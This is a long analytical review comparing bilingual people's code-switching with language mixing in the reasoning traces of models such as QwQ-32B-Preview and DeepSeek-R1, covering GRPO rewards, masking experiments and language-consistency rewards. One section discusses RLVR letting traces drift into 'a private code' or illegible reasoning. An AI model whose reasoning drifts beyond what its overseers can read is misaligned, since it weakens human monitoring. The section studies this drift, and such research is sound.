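Myslín and Levy suggested that a switch alerts listeners to new information. Tomić and Valdés Kroff tested whether listeners treat a switch as such a signal. They showed 30 Spanish-English bilinguals in the United States two pictures at a time, one with a common name and one with a rarer name, and tracked their eye movements. A recorded voice asked them to find one of the pictures, either speaking Spanish up to the name ("Encuentra el dibujo de un ...") or changing to English three words before it ("Encuentra el drawing of a ...").

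After a switch, but before the voice had named either picture, participants looked more at the one with the rarer name. This is good evidence that bilinguals treat a switch as a clue to what comes next, at least when the switch is from Spanish into English, the only direction tested.

Listeners can take a switch as a clue that something unfamiliar is coming, even if speakers don't switch to give that clue. If speakers tend to switch when a word is hard to retrieve, listeners can learn the connection from experience. Listeners also expect something unfamiliar after "um", although people rarely say "um" to be helpful.

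The experiment's timing also differs from that of ordinary speech, because participants had three words in which to react. Myslín and Levy's speakers switched on the unpredictable word itself, so the warning would arrive with the word. Bilinguals slow down slightly before a switch, which may give listeners some notice, but probably not much.

### Whose effort does a switch save?

In *Code-switching in text and speech challenges information-theoretic speaker design*, Bhattacharya and van Schijndel (2026) tried to separate ease of speaking from other reasons for switching. They argue that if people switch only to make speaking easier, the English word should be more predictable in English than its equivalent is in Chinese.

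Bhattacharya and van Schijndel used the 1,476 switched sentences from the forum posts that Calvillo and colleagues collected, and 6,171 switched utterances from Mandarin-English conversations and interviews in South-East Asia. Each sentence had one version entirely in Chinese and one entirely in English. They used simple language models to calculate the surprisal of the word at the switch point in both versions. To make the languages comparable, they divided each figure by the average surprisal of ordinary text in that language. For example, a Chinese word with 12 bits would score 1.5 if Chinese text averaged 8 bits, and an English word with 18 bits would score 2 if English text averaged 9.

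The English words had higher scores than the Chinese ones in both writing and speech, so switching seemed to make the sentence less predictable than staying in Chinese would have. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel conclude that ease of production can't fully explain switching. They suggest that speakers may also be signalling difficulty to the listener, but say their study can't establish this.

The method may favour this result. Most of the switched words are nouns, while the English average includes very predictable words such as "the" and "of". Chinese has no articles, so the gap in predictability between a noun and the average word may be larger in English than in Chinese, even where nobody switched. The researchers also translated the unswitched control sentences into English. Scoring the nouns in those sentences the same way would show how much of the difference comes from the languages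 rather than from switching.

A bigger problem is that a language model's surprisal is a poor measure of what is easy for a particular person. The model used for the forum posts learned English from Wikipedia, not from the housing listings that students read. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel removed obvious cases such as "lease" and "studio", which made up about a quarter of the forum switches, and the effect had the same direction with or without them. But many other words could be easy for a student and still have high surprisal in the model.

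In a smaller check in the same study, three native Mandarin speakers compared the English and Chinese words in 148 of the forum sentences. They judged the Chinese word at least as precise in more than two-thirds of cases, although they often disagreed with one another. Missing or inexact Chinese words are therefore unlikely to explain most of these switches.

Neither collection includes the same person addressing different listeners, so neither directly tests whether the listener matters. Liu's 2021 study of posts on the social media platform WeChat, which Bhattacharya and van Schijndel cite, found that writers adapted their switching to their readers, but it followed only three people.

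### Solving problems alone

Psychologists call self-directed talk private speech when it is aloud and inner speech when it is silent. Lev Vygotsky, the Soviet psychologist whose theory much of this research follows, held that children first use speech with other people and later to guide their own actions. Private speech could therefore keep habits from conversation even when nobody is listening. A reasoning model has a roughly similar history, since it first learns from text that people wrote for readers and then goes through training that scores only its answers.

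There is much less evidence about the language of private thinking than about the language of conversation. Boksay Pap (2015) points out that researchers can't observe inner speech directly and rely mainly on self-report and thinking aloud, both of which have critics. People can probably say which language they count in, as the Russian-speaking students in Spelke and Tsivkin's experiment did, but they are unlikely to remember the word at which they changed language. Thinking aloud gives a record of every word, but it makes the experimenter a listener. *Inner Speech and Language Choice Among Bilingual Adults* (2026) reviews these methods, which are still unsettled.

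*Private Speech During Problem-Solving Activities in Bilingual Speakers* has the design closest to a reasoning trace. Thirty adults, bilingual in English and Spanish from an early age, worked alone on 15 difficult questions, including some on logic, mathematics and family relationships. The researchers recorded them without their knowledge. All the questions were in Spanish, so any English had to come from the participants, much as the English in QwQ-32B-Preview's answers to Chinese problems had to come from the model.

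Recordings like these can show how often people switch when alone, and whether they do so at a technical term, a sum or a mistake. They miss silent reasoning, so someone who mutters in Spanish while counting silently in English will seem to have used only Spanish.

Research on mathematics lessons offers more material, but it involves listeners again. *Using Two Languages When Learning Mathematics*, a review, treats switching during arithmetic separately from switching in conversation, because different fields have studied them in different ways. Planas and Setati (2009) studied immigrant pupils in Catalonia whose first language was Spanish but who learned mathematics in Catalan. If such a pupil begins in Catalan and changes to Spanish to explain an idea to a friend, the reason may be that the mathematics has become harder or that the friend prefers Spanish.

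*Math Education Aspects of Students Who Use Two Languages*, a research brief from the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, warns teachers not to assume that pupils switch languages only because they lack English vocabulary.

### What a reward for answers does to language

A listener who knows no English will object to an English explanation even if it is correct. An answer-only reward contains no such objection, but it can still favour one language. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for RLVR, shows how. The model makes several attempts at each problem (16 in one stage of DeepSeek-R1's training), and each attempt receives a reward *r*. The software then calculates how much better or worse each attempt did than the others:

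*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

*A* is called the advantage. Training makes every token in an attempt, including those that determine the language, more probable if the attempt's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem written in Chinese, four in Chinese and four in English. One of the Chinese attempts and three of the English ones are correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The average advantage is −0.5 for Chinese and +0.5 for English, so training will favour English even though the reward didn't depend on the language.

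If two attempts in each language had been correct, both averages would be zero and the reward would not push the model toward either language. The model's language could still change by chance, or because one language tends to occur with something else that helps. For example, a model that usually double-checks its work in English may come to use more English because double-checking leads to more correct answers.

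Telling a trained model who its reader is might also affect its language choice, since it has learned from text written for many kinds of people. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models mostly mixed languages in the trace and kept the answer in the language of the prompt, which is consistent with treating only the answer as meant for a reader. A simple experiment would be to tell the model that its reader knows only Chinese, or that its reader is bilingual, and see whether the trace changes as well as the answer.

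### Mixing at each stage of training

Li and colleagues compared four related models from Alibaba on the Chinese version of MATH500. The first had only learned to predict text. The second, an ordinary chat model, had also learned to imitate example answers and to produce answers that people prefer. The last two were reasoning models trained with RLVR.

| Model | Problems with mixing | Switches per problem | Tokens between switches |
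|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (text prediction only) | 14.8% | 1.98 | 668 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | 8.8% | 0.36 | 1,987 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 77.4% | 7.22 | 217 |
| QwQ-32B (newer reasoning model) | 29.2% | 6.20 | 586 |

The first three rows fit the idea that the reward replaces the listener. Language mixing falls when people write the examples and judge the answers, and rises sharply when a program judges the answers instead. Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the critical training stage for mixing.

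The fourth row, QwQ-32B, fits less well. It also went through RLVR, but it switches only slightly more often per token than the model trained only to predict text. Li and colleagues suggest that its developers may have constrained its language. QwQ-32B mixes languages on fewer problems than the preview version, but on those problems it switches about 21 times on average, compared with about nine for the preview.

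The DeepSeek models are a more serious difficulty. DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes closest to a pure test because its developers applied RLVR directly to a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and did not reward keeping to one language. R1-Zero mixed languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems, hardly more than the 8.4% for the chat model DeepSeek-V3. The base model mixed on 32.2%, but Li and colleagues disregard that figure because the model often produced irrelevant text. The tests always selected the most probable token, which may have hidden some of R1-Zero's mixing, but these results give little sign that RLVR alone produces a jump like the one in QwQ-32B-Preview.

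Li and colleagues call their claim about RLVR preliminary because they couldn't isolate the training stages. RLVR models usually go through other training too, such as imitating example traces. If the example traces for QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages, the model could have learned to mix before RLVR began.

### Following one model through training

Comparing checkpoints, which are saved versions of a single model, avoids some of these problems. Li and colleagues examined checkpoints from Tina-Open-RS1, a GRPO training run on a small reasoning model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The test problems were in English.

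| Training step | Responses with mixing | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |

Language mixing rose during training, and up to step 800 the mixed responses scored higher than those in one language. Li and colleagues infer that GRPO gave the mixed responses a positive advantage, which reinforced the mixing. At step 1,200 the single-language responses scored higher, but mixing later reached 100%. The reversal in scores may be noise, because the percentages are consistent with a sample of 64 responses, of which only nine would be in one language.

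GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, and the scores don't establish that mixing had an advantage in that comparison. Li and colleagues' reported differences match a comparison with the average of all responses at a checkpoint. If the model mixed languages more on easy problems, mixed responses would score higher overall without doing better on any particular problem. Comparing mixed and unmixed attempts at each problem would remove this doubt.

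It is also unclear how far the result applies to other models. In the same study, two larger models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs never mixed languages on English problems. The checkpoint figures also count responses rather than words, so a response with one stray Chinese word counts the same as one that is half in Chinese.

### A reward for keeping to one language

Developers can put something like a listener back into the reward. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the mixing in R1-Zero to the underlying model's training on several languages, mainly English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a language-consistency reward:

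reward for language = words in the target language / all words in the trace

They added this directly to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, a 1,000-word Chinese trace with two English words loses only 0.002, while a trace entirely in English loses 1, the same as for a wrong answer. The reward therefore discourages abandoning Chinese far more than inserting English words. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, small differences matter more when every attempt in the group is correct, but they remain small when some answers are right and others wrong.

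This could explain why DeepSeek-R1 still mixes languages on many Chinese problems, though only briefly. In the tests by Li and colleagues, 0.38% of the tokens in its responses to Chinese prompts were in another language. Nature Asia (2025), summarising the *Nature* version of the paper, also lists occasional mixing among the model's limitations.

To measure the effect of the language-consistency reward, DeepSeek trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with and without it. Without the reward, the model kept to the target language less and less as training went on. With it, consistency stayed stable, results in mathematics were about the same, and results in coding were slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the weaker coding results because the reward makes the traces easier for people to read.

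Li and colleagues cite the slight drop in coding performance as a sign that mixing languages may help reasoning. Such a small drop is weak evidence for that, especially since their own evidence concerns mathematics. The drop may also vary between models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model that stopped using the intended language when it was rewarded only for accuracy. Adding a reward for language consistency restored the language without reducing accuracy.

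### Convergence on English

RLVR can also leave a model using almost only English. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes GRPO training of small chat models on school mathematics problems in five languages other than English, with a reward that depended on the answers. Two of the models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, had opposite results in Ukrainian and Thai.

| Model and training language | Accuracy before and after | Words in that language before and after |
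|---|---|---|
| Llama, Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Qwen, Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |
| Llama, Thai | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% |
| Qwen, Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |

The proposed explanation is the process in the example of eight attempts. The model sometimes reasons in English, and those attempts succeed more often, so training makes English more likely in later attempts. Qwen's results fit this well, since its accuracy rose far more in Thai, where it switched to English, than in Ukrainian, where it didn't. But Llama gained almost as much in Thai, while still reasoning mostly in Thai, as it did in Ukrainian, where it abandoned the language. Switching to English is evidently not the only way for such a model to improve.

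Training on harder problems can make a model switch languages. After 2,000 steps of training on the school problems, 94.0% of Qwen's words were still in Korean, but only 14.5% were when the training included harder problems. In the Ukrainian experiment, a consistency reward almost completely prevented Llama from switching to English, though it modestly reduced accuracy.

In the 2026 paper *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, training also shifted a model to English, even though the training deliberately used many languages. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, answered each training question five times, once in a language of its choice and four times in languages drawn at random. The reward depended on the answer and its format. When free to choose, the model initially answered 59% of Thai questions in Chinese and 41% in Thai. After one pass through the training data,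 it answered 82% in Chinese, and after three passes, it answered 99.7% in English.

With Bengali questions, the model began with 90% English, moved to 68% Chinese after one pass, and returned to almost entirely English after three. A constant advantage for English wouldn't explain the temporary shift to Chinese. Chinese attempts may have done better early on, or the shift may have begun with other questions and spread to these. Accuracy by language at each stage would help to decide between these explanations, but the study doesn't report it.

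The move to English and the rise in mixing could be parts of the same process. As a model shifts from Chinese to English, its traces may contain more switches at first and then fewer, until they are entirely in English. QwQ-32B-Preview might have stopped partway through this shift. This can't explain the Tina checkpoints, where mixing increased even though the problems were already in English. Convergence on English also doesn't remove every switch, since the model in the 2026 study still put terms and names from the question's language into its English reasoning.

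### Does mixing count as language drift?

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a more general account of what happens to a trace when only the answer counts. If *x* is the problem, *z* the trace and *y* the correct answer, the probability of answering correctly is

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

where the sum covers all possible traces. The expected reward depends only on the total. A model could replace its Chinese traces with English ones, or with a private code, and receive the same reward as long as the new traces led to the correct answer equally often. Training by imitation is different because the examples include the trace, so a model that moves too far from them does worse. Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR sets no upper limit on how far a model's language can move from human language, while imitation does.

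They say that RLVR permits this drift but doesn't cause it by itself. A model trained with reinforcement learning often stays close to the original model if that is enough to solve the problem. They propose that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour, and they tested this on three small models. After RLVR, traces from the Llama and Gemma models were harder for other models to follow than traces from versions trained by imitation. The Qwen model, which already solved many of the problems, showed almost no difference. The experiments didn't measure how often the traces mixed languages.

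The permissive argument correctly explains why nothing stops a trace from changing language when the change doesn't affect the answer, but it doesn't fully explain language mixing. When one language leads to more correct answers, as English did for Qwen in Thai, the reward reinforces switching to that language.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the highest reward a model can reach, and suggest that this may explain why DeepSeek's consistency reward lowered performance. But they acknowledge that the drift in this proof can come entirely from the answers, with the traces unchanged. The proof therefore doesn't show that keeping a trace in one language must reduce accuracy.

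In a footnote, they say it is unclear to what extent language mixing is genuine drift, because bilingual people switch languages too. Elsewhere they discuss R1-Zero's mixing under the heading of illegible reasoning, so they don't settle the matter. The footnote is a reasonable caution, but it doesn't show that mixing isn't drift.

By their own definition, drift depends on how probable a piece of text is for people and for the model, not on whether people ever produce it. They measure it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

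*D* = Σ *P*(text) × ln[*P*(text) / *Q*(text)]

Here *P* is the probability for people and *Q* the probability for the model. Suppose people mixed languages in 5% of their solutions to Chinese problems and a model did so in 77%. Considering only whether a solution is mixed, the divergence would be

0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.77) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.23) ≈ 1.21

The 5% is invented, but the example shows that a model can drift a long way by doing something people also do, only much more often. It could also drift by switching as often as people do but in places where they wouldn't.

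The result depends heavily on which people the model is compared with. Chinese teachers writing solutions for a class probably mix languages very little, while bilingual engineers talking themselves through a problem alone may do it constantly. People working alone are a better comparison for a reasoning trace, and we would need their switch rates on the same problems the model was given.

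## Whether switching improves reasoning

Li and colleagues suggest that QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, switches to English partly to be precise and to use fewer tokens. If so, it should do worse when it can't switch. It did on one set of mathematics problems, and they conclude that language mixing is a useful strategy. But showing that switching can help doesn't establish that the model switches for that reason, or that switching helps a model for the same reasons it helps people.

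### Blocking English tokens

To keep a trace in Chinese, Li and colleagues used a mask, which removed all English tokens from the choices at each step. The software then picked the most probable remaining token. In the invented example where "undefined" narrowly outranks its Chinese equivalents, the mask would make the model write "wú yìyì".

On the Chinese version of MATH500, the mask reduced accuracy from 90.6% to 85.0%, or 28 fewer correct answers out of 500. A paired t-test, which compares the two results for each problem, gave p = 0.0017. If the mask made no difference on average, a gap at least this large would appear less than twice in a thousand experiments.

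The software always picked the top-ranked token, so the mask could change a trace only where that token would have been English. The loss should therefore come almost entirely from the 77.4% of problems where the model mixed languages, and amounts to about 7 points on those problems.

The p-value also gives a rough idea of how many answers changed. If the test was two-sided and scored each answer as right or wrong, the mask changed the result on about 80 problems, turning 54 right answers wrong and 26 wrong answers right. That is a net loss of 28, but the model had originally missed only 47 problems, so blocking English would have corrected more than half of them.

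On the 118 Chinese college-entrance problems, the model did better with the mask than without it. Li and colleagues think the model reasons better in Chinese on these problems but switches to English anyway, out of a habit that usually helps. This is plausible, but they give a significance test only for MATH500. Each entrance problem accounts for 0.85 percentage points of accuracy, so a few answers could change the result.

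### Damage from the mask itself

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a hard constraint on tokens may reduce performance by itself. If, for example, an English token has a probability of 0.90 and the best Chinese one has 0.03, the mask makes the model continue from a word it would rarely have written. If an English token is still the most likely at the next step, the mask blocks it too, and the trace may drift further from anything the model produced in training.

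A control could separate this damage from the loss of English. The software could block the top-ranked *Chinese* token at the same number of places and use the next Chinese one. If accuracy again fell by about 5.6 points, the original result would be weak evidence that losing English hurts reasoning.

The mask may also have blocked some mathematics. Li and colleagues say it follows the same rule as their count of switches, which exempts function names such as "sin". However, the steps they list for applying the mask exempt only text inside brackets, and the model sometimes writes "sinB" without brackets. The model still solved 85% of the problems, so most notation must have survived, but blocking even a few symbols would exaggerate the harm of preventing switches.

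Masking can also raise accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested three reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs on the knights-and-knaves puzzles, restricting the trace to certain scripts but leaving the answer free. For prompts in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, restricting the trace to Latin or Chinese script raised accuracy. For Hindi prompts, Latin script gave relative gains of 44% to 115%. Restricting the trace to the prompt's own script gave the lowest accuracy.

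The effect of a mask therefore depends heavily on which language it leaves available. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing one of them, which counts against a general benefit from mixing. However, a model allowed to use both scripts won't necessarily alternate between them. Similarly, QwQ-32B-Preview did slightly better on MATH500 with English prompts, where it almost never mixed languages, than with Chinese prompts. English insertions may simply have made up for a weakness in its Chinese.

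Another possibility is that the model relies on English because it practised with it. Someone who always multiplies on paper will do worse without paper, even if they could have learned to do it mentally. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare a sudden restriction with a gradual one in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*. For the sudden version, they started the trace of Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, with the equivalent of "Okay" in the language of the question, which moved most of its reasoning out of English. For the gradual version, they trained the base model with a small bonus for correct answers whose traces used enough of the target language, and raised the required share of reasoning steps from 10% to 95%.

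| Accuracy on one set of mathematics questions | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, free to choose its language | 67.4% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, steered into the question's language | 34.6% | 12.8% |
| Trained gradually to use the question's language | 76.9% | 72.5% |
| Trained for correct answers only, reasoning almost entirely in English | 76.0% | 76.2% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because those models had similar training. Keeping to French didn't lower accuracy, and keeping to Japanese lowered it by about 4 points. The sudden restriction lowered accuracy far more on these questions, though it made little difference on a harder set. A drop in accuracy under a sudden restriction is therefore poor evidence that a model couldn't have learned to reason equally well without switching. These results don't cover brief insertions like those of QwQ-32B-Preview.

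### Blocking or forcing one switch

Li and colleagues also tested switches one at a time. Where the model had switched by itself, they blocked that switch and let the trace continue. Where it had stayed in one language but the other was also likely, they could force a switch. They then compared the final answers. A switch was beneficial if the answer was correct only with it, harmful if the answer was correct only without it, and neutral if it made no difference. Adding up the switches they collected gives these totals:

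| Problems | Harmful | Neutral | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 1,104 (9.2%) | 9,622 (80.3%) | 1,260 (10.5%) |
| College entrance | 268 (10.0%) | 2,020 (75.7%) | 382 (14.3%) |

About four switches in five made no difference to the answer, and harmful switches were almost as common as beneficial ones on MATH500. The balance was more favourable on the entrance problems, even though blocking English had helped there. The results of the two experiments can differ because the switch totals include forced switches and switches into Chinese, and a problem with many switches counts many times. Separate figures for natural and forced switches would be the most direct evidence on whether the model's own switches help more often than they harm, but Li and colleagues don't report them.

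Even the labels "beneficial" and "harmful" may have little to do with language. Changing any token can change the rest of a trace, and on a problem the model only just solves or only just misses, this can change the answer. Replacing a Chinese word with a Chinese synonym would show how often that happens. If about 10% of replacements helped and 9% did harm, the MATH500 figures would be no more than the normal effect of changing a token.

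### Predicting which switches help

Li and colleagues then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the effect of a switch before it happens. The probe receives activity from five of the model's layers, the direction of the switch, whether the switch is natural, and the language entropy at that point. During reasoning, it blocks natural switches it predicts will be harmful and forces switches it predicts will be helpful.

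Li and colleagues trained the probe using right and wrong answers, but they also treated a switch as more likely to be beneficial if the trace became much longer without it. The probe therefore learned partly to favour short traces, which makes it harder to interpret as a detector of switches that improve reasoning.

With the probe, accuracy rose by 1.62 ± 1.01 points on MATH500 and by 2.92 ± 2.12 points on the entrance problems. The ± values are standard deviations over five random splits into training and test sets. Each test set had about 100 MATH500 problems or 24 entrance problems, so the average gain was one or two problems on MATH500 and less than one on the entrance problems.

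If the five splits were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the average gains would both just exclude zero, running from about 0.4 to 2.9 points and from about 0.3 to 5.6. But the splits reuse the same problems, so the true uncertainty is larger. The gains are probably real but small, and these figures can't establish which set of problems benefited more.

These results are weaker evidence that the probe had learned *when* to switch. Li and colleagues scored its decisions by adding a point for each harmful switch it blocked or beneficial switch it forced, and subtracting a point for each beneficial switch it blocked or harmful switch it forced. The average score per decision was 0.0056 on MATH500 and 0.00014 on the entrance problems. Assuming about eight possible switches per problem, they calculate expected gains of 4.5 points on MATH500 and 0.1 on the entrance problems. The observed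 gain was larger on the entrance problems, where the probe's decisions had almost no measured value.

A probe trained on MATH500 raised accuracy on the entrance problems by 2.12 points, although its score was slightly negative. The scores may be too noisy to predict gains, but something other than well-chosen switches could also explain the improvement. Comparing the probe with random interventions made equally often and in the same directions would help settle this. Until then, "strategic" is too strong a word for the probe's switches, and even more so for the model's own.

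One of Li and colleagues' examples also shows how easy it is to explain a switch in human terms. In a Chinese trace about tangents, the probe switched the word for "elegant" to English in a sentence about wanting a more elegant method. They explain that calling a solution elegant can sound immodest in Chinese. That might be a good reason for a person to switch, but the probe's training rewarded correct answers and short traces, neither of which depends on modesty.

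### Accurate switches and fluent switches

Lin and Jurgens instead examined unaltered traces to see which kinds of mixing went with correct answers. They had a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, rate each mixed trace from 1 to 3 for accuracy (whether the switched words were the right ones) and fluency (how natural and easy to follow the text was). They also measured density, the share of neighbouring token pairs in different languages.

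In their abstract, they associate dense switching with wrong answers, but density had no significant effect in their initial collection of 7,000 reasoning traces. They found the association in a later analysis of 80,532 responses from three reasoning models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them. The prompts were in seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba.

The later analysis gives each effect as a change in the log odds of a correct answer. The last column of the table converts these changes into percentages for a question that the reasoning model would otherwise have a 50% chance of getting right.

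| Feature of the trace | Change in log odds | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly English, instead of the prompt's language | +0.43 | 60.6% |
| More accurate switching | +0.18 | 54.5% |
| More even balance of languages | +0.18 | 54.5% |
| More fluent switching | −0.07 | 48.3% |
| Denser switching | −0.10 | 47.5% |

All rows except the first are for an increase of one standard deviation. The two analyses don't necessarily conflict, because the effect of density is so small that the analysis of 7,000 traces could easily have missed it. They also used different models, languages and questions.

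A trace with an even balance and few switches has long stretches in each language. For example, a trace that is half Hindi and half English is perfectly balanced even if it switches only once. By contrast, the traces of QwQ-32B-Preview are mostly Chinese, with a few short English phrases. Their balance is not the kind associated with correct answers, if that association also holds for Chinese.

In the initial collection, accurate switching was also associated with correct answers and fluent switching with wrong ones. The two ratings can differ because smooth text can use the wrong words, as it often did with Burmese prompts. But the accuracy result may be partly circular, because the rating model read the whole trace and may have marked down the vocabulary when the reasoning was confused. Lin and Jurgens checked the fluency ratings against those in another dataset and found a moderate correlation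 of 0.45, but they describe no such check for accuracy.

These associations don't show that changing how a model mixes languages would change its answers. Lin and Jurgens also tried to change the mixing, by fine-tuning the three models on different kinds of examples. One kind came from a stronger model that had mixed languages on its own. In another, a program had replaced randomly chosen steps of English reasoning with translations. If the placement of switches matters, the stronger model's examples should have helped more. They raised accuracy by 0.35 points, compared with 0.27 for the random replacements, and neither gain was statistically significant. However, the training hardly changed how the models mixed languages, so it was a weak test.

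Training on ordinary translation changed how the models mixed languages. In the statistical model, those changes account for a gain of 0.56 points, but overall accuracy fell by 0.08 points, apparently because the training had other effects that cancelled the gain. Accuracy rose by 1.70 points in the four languages with the least training data, which is some evidence that the training helped where the models were weakest.

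### Teaching a model to mix Korean and English

The clearest case of useful mixing comes from a study in which the researchers chose what to write in each language. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted models to reason well about Korean questions. Models reasoning in English tend to mistranslate the question, especially when it concerns Korean culture, while models reasoning in Korean tend to reason less well. The researchers therefore had a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, write traces mostly in English but keep names, quotations and key terms in Korean. They discarded any trace in which Korean characters made up less than 5% or more than 20% of the text.

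They then trained two chat models, Gemma-3-4B and Kanana-1.5-8B, to imitate traces in English, in Korean or in the mixture, using supervised learning and no reinforcement learning. The table gives the models' scores on tests of Korean language and culture, translated competition mathematics, and Korean exam questions.

| Model and language of reasoning | Language and culture | Mathematics | Exams |
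|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, English | 50.3 | 48.1 | 52.2 |
| Gemma, Korean | 40.6 | 25.6 | 42.5 |
| Gemma, mixed | 54.9 | 55.8 | 53.0 |
| Kanana, English | 66.2 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
| Kanana, Korean | 67.2 | 31.8 | 53.4 |
| Kanana, mixed | 74.6 | 57.4 | 64.4 |

Mixing had the highest score in five of the six comparisons. Its large advantage over Korean in mathematics mostly reflects the strength of English, so the comparison with English is more informative. Compared with English, mixing raised both models' scores on language and culture, by 4.6 and 8.4 points, and barely changed their exam scores. In mathematics, it helped Gemma but hurt Kanana. If the test had 129 problems, as the scores suggest, Gemma gained ten correct answers and Kanana lost four. Son and colleagues ran each version only once, with random sampling, so differences of this size could easily change in another run.

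The gain on cultural questions makes sense, because a Korean term can lose information in translation, and keeping it avoids the loss. This is close to what people mean by switching for precision. This explanation doesn't apply well to "undefined" in a Chinese trace, because Chinese has a good term for it and the English word wasn't in the question. The gain also doesn't explain why models switch by themselves, since Son and colleagues chose which words stayed in Korean and trained the models to copy the pattern.

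### A useful effect and a cause

Even if language mixing improves a model's answers, it could have some other cause, such as mixed-language examples in the training data.

The claim that the model switches because switching helps could mean that it switches where doing so will help with the current problem. The entrance problems are evidence against this, since the model kept switching where staying in Chinese worked better. The claim could also mean that switching led to more correct answers during training, and the reward made it a habit. The entrance problems are compatible with this, because a habit can persist where it no longer helps.

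Researchers could test for such a habit by running reinforcement learning twice from the same starting model, once on Chinese problems where switching to English usually helps and once on Chinese problems where it usually does harm. If the habit forms because switching is useful, mixing should increase in the first run and decrease in the second. If mixing increased equally in both, the cause would have to be something else.

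For people, the measured benefits of switching are mostly about ease. Bilinguals name pictures faster when they can choose the language, and a student who can't find an English word can fall back on Chinese. Those experiments didn't test whether switching leads people to more correct solutions. The studies of models count correct answers but provide little evidence about ease.

The precision and saved-effort explanations also predict different results when English is blocked. If English helps because it is more precise, an unambiguous Chinese phrase should work just as well. To test this, researchers could replace "undefined" with "wú yìyì" in the trace and let the model continue. This would disrupt the trace less than masking English tokens, which makes the model use the highest-ranked Chinese token even if it begins the wrong word. If English helps by saving effort, blocking it should mainly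 make traces longer. Accuracy should fall only if the extra length causes mistakes, because a model has no limited attention that a shorter word could free for the next step.

English might also help because training may have taught QwQ-32B-Preview to check its work mainly after the English word "wait". If so, a mask that blocks the word could also prevent the check. Researchers could test this by inserting the Chinese equivalent where the model would have written "wait". If the model then corrected itself less often than it does after "wait", the benefit of switching would come from a habit tied to one English word.

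## Where the resemblance could come from

Bilingual engineers and QwQ-32B-Preview both seem to default to English for some technical terms, and people and models both sometimes switch language when an attempt is failing. These similarities could have several explanations, which lead to different predictions.

Reasoning models may switch languages as bilinguals do because they copy bilingual writing. Bilingual people mix languages in forum posts, lecture notes and reviews, and models trained on that text learn to continue it. A model that copies should switch where people switch, follow the same grammar, and combine the same languages.

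Alternatively, people and models may switch in similar ways because both have to choose between two vocabularies under similar demands. A term that is much easier to produce in English will tend to come out in English, whether a student or a program is producing it. If so, a model should switch even if its training text contained no mixed sentences.

The resemblance may also come from using the same word for different things. "Difficulty" can mean how hard it is for a student to name pictures while listening for a tone, or for a model to solve an olympiad problem. If the two have only the word in common, more precise measurements should show how they differ.

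| | Copying | Shared pressure | Loose description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text without any mixing | Little or no switching | Switching continues | No prediction |
| Languages combined | Those that people combine | Those in which the model performs best | No reason to expect a match with people |
| Places where switches occur | Where people switch in the training text | Where the other language has an advantage | Similar to people's only under broad labels |

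More than one of these explanations could be right. A model might copy a heading like "Final Answer" but start a new attempt in English because English attempts succeed more often. Some of the apparent matches come from describing the triggers loosely. Reasoning models mixed languages more on harder problems, whereas distracted students switched slightly less. In the research on predictability, "uncertainty" meant the listener's uncertainty in studies of people, but the system's own uncertainty in the study of Command R.

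### Levels of explanation

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry them out. A shopkeeper with an abacus and a phone with a calculator solve the same problem when they add up a bill, but they use different steps and parts.

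The shared-pressure explanation is a claim about the computational level. It could be true even if models have nothing like the suppression that Green describes in bilinguals, because suppression belongs to the algorithmic level. But it requires models and bilinguals to face similar problems, so the best human comparison is again a bilingual working alone.

A model could match bilinguals' behaviour by copying it, without matching them at any of Marr's levels. A player piano slows down where the pianist who recorded the roll slowed down for a hard passage, though the passage isn't hard for the piano. Similarly, a model trained on human text could switch language at words that bilinguals find hard to retrieve, even if it has no difficulty with those words.

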